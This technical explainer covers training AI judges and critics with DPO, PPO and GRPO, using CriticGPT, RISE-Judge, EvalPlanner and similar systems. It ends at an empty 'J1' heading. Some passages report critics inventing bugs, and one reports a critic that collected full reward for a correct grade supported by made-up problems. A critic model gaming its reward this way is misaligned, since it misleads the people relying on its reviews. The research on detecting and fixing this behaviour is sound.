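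Labels based on verdicts don't fit the Bradley-Terry model well, because a right verdict is always preferred to a wrong one. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected judgments grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. β slows the critic's drift from the reference model but doesn't stop it, so how far the critic drifts also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

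### When both judgments become less likely

The prism problem again serves as the example, with β set to 0.1. The preferred judgment points out the faulty division, and the rejected one praises answer 2 for being concise. Before training, the critic is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | First result | Second result |
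|---|---|---|
| Change in log probability of the preferred judgment | +2 | −5 |
| Change in log probability of the rejected judgment | −4 | −11 |
| Margin | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Chance of writing the preferred judgment | 7.4 times higher | 148 times lower |

The loss is the same for both results, even though in the second the critic has almost stopped writing the good judgment. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred text's probability. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts commonly fall together.

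Since all probabilities add up to 1, other judgments must have become more likely. If they are paraphrases of the preferred judgment, the change is harmless. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word replies and showed that the change can also be harmful. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. In a judge, the second kind of shift would preserve the verdict's meaning, but a program that expects an exact format might fail to read it.

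The same problem appeared with longer texts. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies, lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so making the rejected refusal less likely also made refusals in general less likely.

Direct preference training can make preferred answers less likely when their hidden states are similar to those of the rejected answers. To score this similarity, sum the hidden states over each text, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the inner product of the preferred sum with itself. In UltraFeedback, training on the pairs with the highest scores made the preferred answers less likely, while training on the pairs with the lowest scores made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the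 effect.

Judgment pairs seem especially prone to displacement because both judgments discuss the same answers in the same format and usually come from the same model. They may agree on everything until one makes a division error. But these experiments used ordinary answers and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often displacement harms a critic.

### Adding a supervised term

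Many recipes add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred judgment:

total loss = DPO loss + α × (−log π(j⁺ | x))

The supervised loss, whose weight α the developer sets, distinguishes the two results in the table. Suppose the preferred judgment has 100 tokens and a log probability of −60 under the reference model. The average supervised loss per token is then 0.58 in the first result and 0.65 in the second. With α at 1, the total losses are 1.02 and 1.09, so training now favors the first result.

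A published value of α is hard to interpret without knowing whether the supervised loss is summed or averaged over tokens. At the start of training with β at 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the preferred judgment's log probability has a magnitude of 0.05. A supervised term with α at 0.2 adds 0.2 if its loss is summed, which is four times as much, but only 0.001 if its loss is averaged over a 200-token judgment.

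Wang, Xu and colleagues gave the supervised term full weight but divided it by the combined length of the input and the judgment. They reasoned that a judgment with the right verdict is close to an ideal answer, so it is worth imitating as well as preferring. Ye and colleagues set the term's weight, α, to one millionth for Con-J, so Con-J's results come almost entirely from DPO.

The supervised term trains the critic to imitate the whole preferred judgment, including any weak reasons that preceded the right verdict. Better data may also be more effective than adding this term. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the fall in refusals, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues got a larger improvement by training only on the 5% of pairs whose two replies were least similar.

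### DPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

Four papers compare supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments with a version that also uses DPO. In one of them, *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter judge. SFR-Judge is the family of judges from Wang, Xu and colleagues.

| Judge | Test | Untrained model | Supervised only | With DPO |
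|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, 7B | Held-out mathematics pairs | 63.4% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | Average of seven tests of answer pairs | 71.3% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| RISE-Judge, 32B | RewardBench | 87.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| EvalPlanner, 70B, on a small training set | RewardBench | 84.0% | 86.8% | 90.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone added 0.7 to 2.8 points, and DPO added another 3.7 to 20.8. The agreement between these results is good evidence that a judge learns something from rejected judgments that it doesn't learn from correct ones. But the comparisons aren't perfectly matched. For example, RISE-Judge's DPO stage used additional data, and its untrained baseline is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, although its training started from the base version. The supervised versions also had only one round of training, while the Self-Taught Evaluators judge gained 12.9 points on RewardBench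 over five rounds, so these results don't show that DPO is better than repeated fine-tuning on fresh correct judgments.

### Con-J and a scoring head on the same data

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and an ordinary reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same human preferences.

| | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
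| Reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Con-J's advantage over the reward model was statistically significant only for creative writing. On mathematics and code, Con-J would give a developer written reasons, which take time to generate, but no clear improvement in accuracy. Con-J was less vulnerable to misleading data, however. After both were trained on pairs with a planted cue in style or length, Con-J was more accurate on pairs where the cue was absent or reversed.

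### The SFR judges

The judges trained by Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged 80.9% with 8 billion parameters, 81.5% with 12 billion and 84.3% with 70 billion on seven pairwise comparison tests, while GPT-4o averaged 76.8%. On six of the tests, each judge's reported score is the better of its results from the two answer orders. This raises every judge's average, especially for judges whose scores differ greatly between the two orders.

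DPO's benefit depended on the task. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the full recipe raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 7.7 points on answer pairs but by only 2.6 points on yes-or-no decisions, from 82.8% to 85.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the correlation between the judge's ratings of single answers and the reference ratings from 0.55 to 0.66, and the full recipe raised it only slightly further, to 0.68.

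Without the verdict-only judgment pairs, the gain on answer pairs was only 3.1 points. Wang, Xu and colleagues didn't train a version without the pairs that contain both a critique and a verdict, so the ablation doesn't show how much the critiques in the training data contribute.

GPT-4 evaluated the judges' critiques by breaking each one into simple statements and checking them. Precision is the share of all statements in a critique that are true, not just of those claiming a fault, and recall is measured against a critique by GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter judge had 93.1% precision and 70.5% recall, compared with 77.6% and 59.6% for the Self-Taught Evaluators judge and 83.2% and 60.7% for critiques written by people. The results suggest that the judge rarely invents things, but they don't show that it finds the fault that decides a comparison.

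### RISE-Judge

Yu and colleagues used the inputs that a filter would normally discard. GPT-4o judged every answer pair in both orders. If it was right both times, its judgments became examples for supervised fine-tuning. If it was wrong or inconsistent, the fine-tuned judge wrote six new judgments, which Yu and colleagues sorted into judgment pairs for DPO. The data for the second stage is therefore mostly difficult inputs. It probably also has a disproportionate share of wrong labels, since GPT-4o may disagree with a label because the label is wrong.

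Each stage used about 20,000 examples, with β at 0.1 and α at 0.2. The finished judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, the same as the 70-billion-parameter SFR judge, which was trained on 680,000 pairs. Most of the gain seems to come from DPO. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 91.8% when trained with DPO but without the added supervised stage. The 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance on a test of about 3,000 pairs.

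Yu and colleagues also used RISE-Judge to label training data for an internal model. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge compared them in a knockout tournament to find the two best and two worst. They then trained the model on these answers with DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark that GPT-4o graded out of 10, the model scored 7.20 before training, 7.40 after training on GPT-4o's labels and 7.60 after training on RISE-Judge's labels.

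This result is encouraging, but the published averages look odd. RISE-Judge's advantage was 0.02 points on the language part of AlignBench and 0.11 on the reasoning part, yet 0.20 on the average. Each average is also lower than both of its parts. The paper doesn't explain this, and the result comes from one unnamed model, so the result is weak evidence that RISE-Judge gives better labels than GPT-4o.

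Wang, Xu and colleagues found similar evidence when they used their largest SFR judge to pick the best and worst answers for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The resulting model beat GPT-4 Turbo 42.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% when the labels came from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model. Having the judge rewrite the poor answers in response to its critiques raised the win rate to 44.3%. But the rate was 43.6% when a Llama model that hadn't been trained as a judge did the rewriting, so the judge's training made little difference to this step.

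### EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner, introduced by Saha and colleagues in January 2025, divides a judgment into a plan, its execution and a verdict. In one example, the task is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a short description. One answer gives both, and the other adds the location and price. The plan is to check that the answer gives the two requested facts, that they match the description, and that nothing else is included. The judge carries out the plan, finds that the second answer includes unrequested information, and chooses the first.

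The plan also includes a reference answer, which gives the type as "French pub". Both answers say only "pub", so the judge marks both down. This doesn't affect the verdict, but it shows how a debatable item in a plan can carry over into the judgment.

Saha and colleagues let the model decide what a plan should contain. When trained on a small dataset, the model scored 86.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.9% when every plan had to be a list of criteria and 84.8% when every plan had to be a list of questions.

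They train the judge in three steps:

1. The starting model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, judges 5,000 answer pairs. It then trains by supervised fine-tuning on one correct judgment of each, which teaches it the format.
2. The fine-tuned judge trains with DPO on correct and incorrect judgments from the same batch.
3. The resulting judge writes judgments of about 17,000 new answer pairs and trains on these with DPO.

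The process therefore has one supervised round and two DPO rounds. The second DPO round makes the method partly online, because its examples come from the judge produced by the first DPO round. Mistakes the judge has stopped making rarely appear among the new rejected judgments, and DPO can now make any newly developed mistakes less likely.

Fresh judgments seem to have helped more than more data did. One DPO round on 5,000 answer pairs gave 92.3% on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5%. Splitting the same 22,000 pairs across two rounds gave 93.9%. The 1.4-point difference is about twice its standard error if the two judges' mistakes are independent. That is fairly good evidence, although it comes from single training runs.

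On JudgeBench, the gain depended on the starting model. Training raised position-consistent accuracy from 48.6% to 56.6% with Llama-3.3-70B but hardly changed it with Llama-3.1-70B (50.3% to 50.9%). On RM-Bench, both models gained more than 12 points.

The DPO loss may do little to improve the plans, although Saha and colleagues present the method as improving both plans and their execution. The two judgments in a pair begin with the same plan, so the plan's log probability cancels out of the margin and DPO trains only what comes after it. The supervised round does train the judge to write plans, and DPO's changes to the model's shared weights may affect them too. Training the choice of plan directly would require pairs in which the preferred plan usually led to the right verdict and the rejected plan usually led to the wrong one.

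### Settings to choose

With β at 0.1, reaching a margin of 3 requires the gap between the log probabilities of the two judgments to grow by 30 relative to the reference model. With β at 0.5, it needs to grow by only 6, so the critic stays closer to its starting point. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.7 when they trained their 8-billion-parameter judge further on 12,500 pairs about answers based on supplied documents. The smallest value gave the best accuracy on that task, 55.6%, with only a small loss on general tests. They were specializing a judge that was already well trained, so 0.01 may be too low for training one from scratch.

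Yu and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both used a learning rate about 20 times lower for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. Saha and colleagues also saved a copy of the judge every 100 steps and used a small validation set to decide when to stop. This makes sense because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between preferred and rejected judgments grows, however large the margin already is.

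A second round of training requires sampling and sorting a new set of judgments. EvalPlanner's results suggest saving some answer pairs for this round rather than using them all in the first. Sampling more judgments per pair can also help. On a small training set, increasing the number from 12 to 40 raised EvalPlanner's RewardBench score from 88.8% to 90.5%.

The critic itself is the natural source of rejected judgments, because DPO then lowers the probability of mistakes the critic actually makes. If a weaker model writes them, the critic may already be very unlikely to produce anything similar, so lowering their probability further changes little. The critic can also learn the difference between the two models' styles instead of the difference between their verdicts. Using one source for both judgments avoids that problem but makes the judgments more alike, which increases the risk of displacement.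 When a teacher writes both, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred texts and using the result as the reference model, so that the training texts are closer to what that model would write.

### Signs of trouble

The loss and the margin can both improve while the critic gets worse, so a developer should also track the log probability of the preferred judgments. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement, a fall in this probability, on held-out data as well as on the training set, so a validation set can reveal it. If the preferred judgments are becoming less likely, the developer should read what the critic writes in their place. An increase in judgments without a readable verdict would be an early sign that the critic is getting worse.

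Verdicts may also improve while the critiques become formulaic or, as with Con-J, less consistent with the verdicts. A simple check for formulaic critiques is to hide the verdicts in the validation set and see whether a reader can match each critique to its answer pair. A critique that praises one answer as "clearer and more detailed" would fit almost any pair.

Ye and colleagues tested whether Con-J's critiques could help another judge by giving them to the untrained Qwen model. Its accuracy improved, and critiques from better-trained versions of Con-J improved it more. But a critique usually reveals which answer it favors, so the Qwen model may have just copied Con-J's choice. Removing statements of preference from the critiques would better test whether the reasons themselves help.

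A critic's accuracy may stop improving even as the developer adds data. RISE-Judge did not clearly improve when Yu and colleagues doubled its judgment pairs from 20,000 to 40,000. One possible reason is that the stored judgments no longer resemble the critic's current ones. To check this, the developer can sample new judgments of the same inputs from the critic, then compare the average log probability per token that the critic assigns to the new and stored judgments. If the stored judgments have become much less likely than the new ones, collecting new pairs from the current critic is probably more useful than adding more old ones. If the two are still similar, the cause is more likely to be wrong labels or inputs that are too easy.

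## Training a critic against a reward model for critiques

The DPO recipes above depend on a label that shows which verdict is right, but a critic that reviews code often gives only a list of complaints, with no verdict. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another makes only two minor complaints. No program can decide which is more useful, so a person has to. But reinforcement learning produces far more critiques than people can read, so a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and scores the rest.

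OpenAI trained CriticGPT this way in 2024. The GPT-4 models used are long out of date, but CriticGPT is still a good example of the method because the paper covers every stage, from collecting ratings to testing the critic on real mistakes.

### How CriticGPT learned

CriticGPT reads a question and a program written to answer it, then quotes passages from the program and comments on them. In one case, the program should open files only from the directory "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir", and CriticGPT objects that a directory with a similar name would pass. The objection is sound, since the check would accept "/safedir2/passwords.txt".

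Training went as follows:

1. A contractor edited a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if he or she had found it in a code review. For example, a function meant to return n separate lists might now return the same list n times, so that changing one changes them all.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise tried a harder one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly.
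3. The contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. PPO trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions: whether it pointed out the known bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the other critiques. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the last rating. It asked contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, but each contractor decided how to weigh nitpicks against real bugs.

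A comparison of four critiques gives six pairs, and a reward model can learn from each pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, as it would from pairs of answers. The published token counts imply about 7,300 altered programs, 5,700 unaltered ones, and about 45,000 model-written critiques in total. This dataset is small, but the reward model also learned from as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as the available compute allowed.

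### What PPO does with the score

During PPO, the critic writes a critique and the reward model scores it. The value model predicts that score. The advantage, A, is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a critique scores 2.0 and the value model predicted 1.2, A is 0.8, and the critique should become more likely.

PPO limits how far one batch of critiques can change the critic. For each token, ρ is its probability under the current critic divided by its probability when the critic wrote it. Training maximizes the average of

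min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the objective stops rewarding an increase once the token has become 20% more likely. It likewise stops rewarding a decrease once a token with a negative advantage has become 20% less likely. The critic then writes new critiques and the process repeats. The KL penalty is separate and limits drift from the reference model over the whole of training.

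The value model makes a new prediction after every token, so PPO can give different parts of a critique different advantages. Suppose the critic describes a real bug and then reports a bug in a correct line, and the predicted score falls from 1.5 to 0.6 during the false report. PPO can make the false report less likely while making the rest of the critique more likely. GRPO, in its usual form, would give both parts the same advantage. This benefit depends on the value model detecting the false report, and training that model takes extra compute.

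### Why contractors inserted bugs

OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT before rating critiques of them, so each contractor knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Many unmodified programs have no serious fault, and contractors rating critiques of them may struggle to check an obscure complaint or notice what a critique has missed.

The known bug made ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the bug than on whether it was comprehensive, had a nitpick or invented a problem. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the form described a known bug. They often disagreed on ordinary programs with low ratings and no such description.

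McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings for unaltered programs. These critics were much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs in automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of the human raters, though the paper gives no figures. They suggest that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. Leaving out the altered programs may also have reduced the amount of training data and the number of serious bugs in it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from disagreement among raters.

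To check whether the inserted bugs contained a cue that made them easy to detect, the team trained classifiers to distinguish altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers had difficulty and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that there was no trivial cue. The classifiers also poorly predicted which bugs a critic could find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

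A drawback of this data is that the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs reviewers had already caught in ChatGPT's work. During reinforcement learning, the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Developers who use this method should therefore test the critic on natural mistakes.

### CriticGPT's results

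Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the relevant library. They were typical of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT, not the best reviewers available.

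The team trained critics of several sizes and compared them with prompted ChatGPT models of the same sizes. They extrapolated the ChatGPT trend and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies to the same kind of bug that the critic was trained on.

The results on natural bugs were more modest. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's at the same rate. The first figure appears in the paper's abstract and the second in OpenAI's announcement, and the paper's detailed results confirm both.

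| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference for the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still lie above 50%.

The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic raised an issue, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

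These two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the 24% covers only answers the critic complained about, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic complained about half the answers, people would have confirmed problems in 12% of all answers. People may also have accepted some faults the critic invented. Still, the result is good evidence that a critic trained to review code can find real mistakes in other kinds of answers.

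In one setting where the right answer was known, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed its tests, without running any code. The team had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed, but gave the critic only one attempt at critiquing each, and they suspect that this imbalance explains the failure.

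### Missed bugs and invented bugs

The reward model has to work out from the program whether a complaint is true, and when it can't, it scores the complaint on how plausible it sounds. In this project the reward model and the critic also started from the same checkpoint, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. The contractors' ratings were biased too. For example, contractors tended to rate their own critiques too highly.

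CriticGPT still made doubtful complaints after training. In the "/safedir" case, it also warned that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although the task didn't ask for anything more. McAleese and colleagues cite this as an example of the critic overstating some problems.

Longer critiques identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The overall rating combines both effects into one number, so a reward model trained on it learns a single balance between them, which may not suit every use.

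The team therefore added a search that can change the balance after training. The search makes the critic begin a comment by inserting the mark that opens a quoted passage. The critic writes four continuations, and the reward model selects the best two. The search then forces another quoted passage onto each, with four new continuations apiece, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest value of

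reward model score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Short critique | Long critique |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | 2 | 5 |
| Reward model score | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the search select the longer critique, even though the reward model scores the shorter one higher. The team tried four values, which produced critiques with an average of two to five highlighted passages. Larger values made the critiques more comprehensive, but more of them contained nitpicks or invented bugs. In most of the published results, "CriticGPT" refers to the trained critic with a setting that produced four passages on average.

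Without the search, the critic trained by reinforcement learning was more cautious. Its complaints were more often right, but its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on natural bugs, partly because ChatGPT had received more training. The critic had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

The same search improved prompted ChatGPT's critiques, but no setting made them as precise as the trained critic's. Reinforcement learning therefore improved precision more than choosing among ChatGPT's critiques did.

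People working with CriticGPT balanced comprehensiveness against invented bugs better than any setting of the search did. They started from the critic's comments, often deleted some, and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

### Choosing the balance

McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would best help people supervise a model. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings and training a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

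In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe the code reviewer OpenAI built into GPT-5-Codex and its successor. They credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but say it wasn't suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs. In their tests, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it read only the proposed change.

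They gave precision priority over recall because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Their estimate of a comment's value is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If it concerns a style problem and catching that problem saves only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right.

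When the critic supplies the reward for training a code-writing model, Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms than they would when it reviews code for people. They treat reviewing for people as a separate training task, partly because a model that learns to score well with one checker may pick up habits that make its reviews worse.

Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. That suggests many of the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The post is evidence about which balance works for developers. It doesn't describe the reward that trained the reviewer, so it doesn't show whether a learned reward model for critiques is the best way to reach that balance.

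### Replacing the human ratings

Ratings like CriticGPT's are expensive. In October 2024, *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* introduced MultiCritique, which replaces them with preferences filtered by the quality of the answers revised using each critique. A preference is doubtful if the preferred critique leads to worse revisions than the rejected one.

Removing doubtful preferences matters because PPO trains the critic to write critiques the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. CriticGPT's poor results without inserted bugs suggest that inconsistent preferences make wrong scores more common.

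A developer can also skip the reward model and prompt a strong general model to score each critique during training. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, did this for creative writing and research reports, which have no checkable answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with GRPO, using scores from gpt-oss-120B. To test the critic, they gave its critiques to another 8-billion-parameter model, which revised its own answers to writing tasks.

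| Feedback for the revision | Gain on WritingBench, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Critique by prompted gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on scores for its critiques alone | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on scores that also considered the revision | 2.78 |

Training on scores for critiques alone produced a more useful critic than prompting a model 15 times larger. In a separate experiment, however, Kim and colleagues found that larger critics' critiques scored higher but, on average, helped a given model's revisions little more than smaller critics' did. A rater who sees only the critique can't tell whether the model receiving it can use it.

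### Scoring critiques alongside verdicts

A reward model for critiques is also useful when the verdict can be checked. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the problems in a mathematical proof and grade the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the critic for matching experts' grades, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing problems, as long as its grade was right.

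They had experts rate the critic's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. Unlike CriticGPT's reward model, the meta-verifier writes out the faults it finds in an analysis before scoring it. The critic's new reward was

format × closeness to the expert grade × meta-verifier's score

The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms are multiplied, the critic gets no reward for a correct grade when the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0. If the terms were added, the critic would still get partial credit for a correct grade supported by invented problems.

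The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's scores were also the reward, some improvement in them was almost certain, whether or not experts would have rated the new analyses higher.

In October 2026 Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced the single rating with a checklist. One model, trained on 12,000 examples with human critiques, lists the key points that a critique of a given answer pair should cover. Another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these marks, the critique's score is

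2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The critic receives this score, multiplied by a weight, in addition to the reward for a right verdict.

In the French Revolution case, suppose the key points are that answer A covers several causes, that A is better structured, and that B gets the history wrong. The critic gets the points about A right but calls B factually correct, so m is 2, e is 1 and the score is 0.67. If it had left out B's accuracy, the score would have been 0.80. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the key points, so misstating a point lowers it more than omitting the point does, because a misstatement lowers both precision and recall while an omission lowers only recall.

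However, the checklist doesn't penalize an invented fault unless it contradicts a key point. Li and colleagues report that their critics, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, outperform their baselines on seven benchmarks, but benchmarks of this kind mainly test verdicts and wouldn't reveal an increase in invented faults.

### The missing comparison with DPO

McAleese and colleagues did not test DPO on the ratings they collected. They compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT and with people, so their results show that the whole procedure worked, but not whether it needed PPO or a separate reward model. DPO had been available for a year, and the ratings would have suited it because each comparison of four critiques contains six pairs to train on.

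DPO might have had more trouble than PPO with the critiques that contractors wrote. Three of the six pairs in each comparison include one, so the critic could learn to tell a person's style from a model's instead of learning to find bugs. A reward model can learn the same shortcut, but PPO trains the critic on critiques it wrote itself. The search would also have needed another way to score critiques without the reward model. It could use DPO's implicit reward, but that reward handles new wording poorly, so using it to score 28 differently worded critiques would be risky.

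*Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) combined inserted errors with DPO. GPT-4o added one to five false details to answers about images, and three models wrote critiques of the altered answers. Each critique's score came mainly from the Jaccard index, which is the number of inserted errors the critique found divided by the number of distinct errors either inserted or reported. If an answer has four inserted errors, a critique that reports three of them and nothing else scores 0.75, while one that reports all four along with eight invented errors scores 0.33. The score penalizes missed and invented errors without human raters, but it also counts a real error that was not inserted as invented.

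They trained a 7-billion-parameter critic with DPO on pairs ranked by these scores. When a model of the same size used its critiques, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.2% on MathVista, a test of math problems with images, but fell from 60.7% to 56.2% on MMStar, another test that uses images. These figures compare answers with and without a critic, so they don't show what DPO contributed or whether PPO would have done better.

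*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) argues for numerical rewards over DPO because they also capture how much better one critique is than another. If three critiques score 7, 6 and 1, for example, DPO treats the pair of 7 and 6 the same as the pair of 7 and 1. This argument is strongest when the scores are measured directly. A Bradley-Terry reward model is also trained only on which critique people preferred in each pair, and has to infer the size of the difference from many comparisons.

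## Reinforcement learning on the correctness of verdicts

A judge that ends in a verdict doesn't need a reward model trained on ratings, because a few lines of code can check the verdict once the better answer in a pair is known. In 2025 several groups realized that this made judging suitable for the kind of reinforcement learning that had taught models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason about mathematics. The judge can write any critique, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. Nobody has to write or rate critiques, and the judge doesn't have to imitate a teacher model's critiques.

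### How GRPO uses a group of judgments

Most of these judges train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which does without PPO's value model. For each input, the current judge writes a group of judgments, and each one receives a reward R. Its advantage is

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then maximizes the average, over the judgments in the group and the tokens in each judgment, of

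min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is PPO's clipped objective, where ρ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the judge wrote it. The second part is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Every token in a judgment has the same advantage, so if a judgment ends in the wrong verdict, its sound steps become less likely along with its mistakes. The objective in *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also divides each judgment's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong judgment of 1,000 tokens is pushed down half as hard as each token in one of 500.

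Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the prism problem and six choose answer 1, the correct verdict. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.43. Each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = +0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73. The advantages add up to zero, so the two wrong judgments together get as much weight as the six correct ones. The formula used here, from *FairJudge*, divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less than the group size gives advantages of +0.54 and −1.62.

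| Correct judgments out of eight | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | None in the group |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | None in the group | 0 |

The rarer outcome in a group gets the advantage of larger magnitude. This helps when only one judgment in eight finds an error, but it also makes wrong labels more harmful. If seven judgments correctly favor answer 1 but answer 2 is labeled as better, the one mistaken judgment gets an advantage of +2.65.

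### Choosing examples that teach something

When the judgments in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. Generating the judgments still takes computation, but only the KL penalty affects the judge's weights.

Groups of judgments that are all right or all wrong can be common. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right about an answer pair, 59% of groups of five judgments will be all right. If the chance is 50%, only about 6% of groups of five will be all right or all wrong. A developer can therefore save computation by sampling several judgments of each candidate pair before training and dropping the pairs that the starting model always gets right.

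Some of the pairs that the judge always gets wrong are mislabeled, but it may learn to get others right, so rechecking these pairs during training is better than discarding them permanently.

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will still be right about half the time, so a pair that gets both right and wrong verdicts isn't necessarily a useful training example. When the judge is guessing, its rewards will vary, but they won't depend on the quality of its reasoning, so training on them may only teach it the label for that pair.

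### J1

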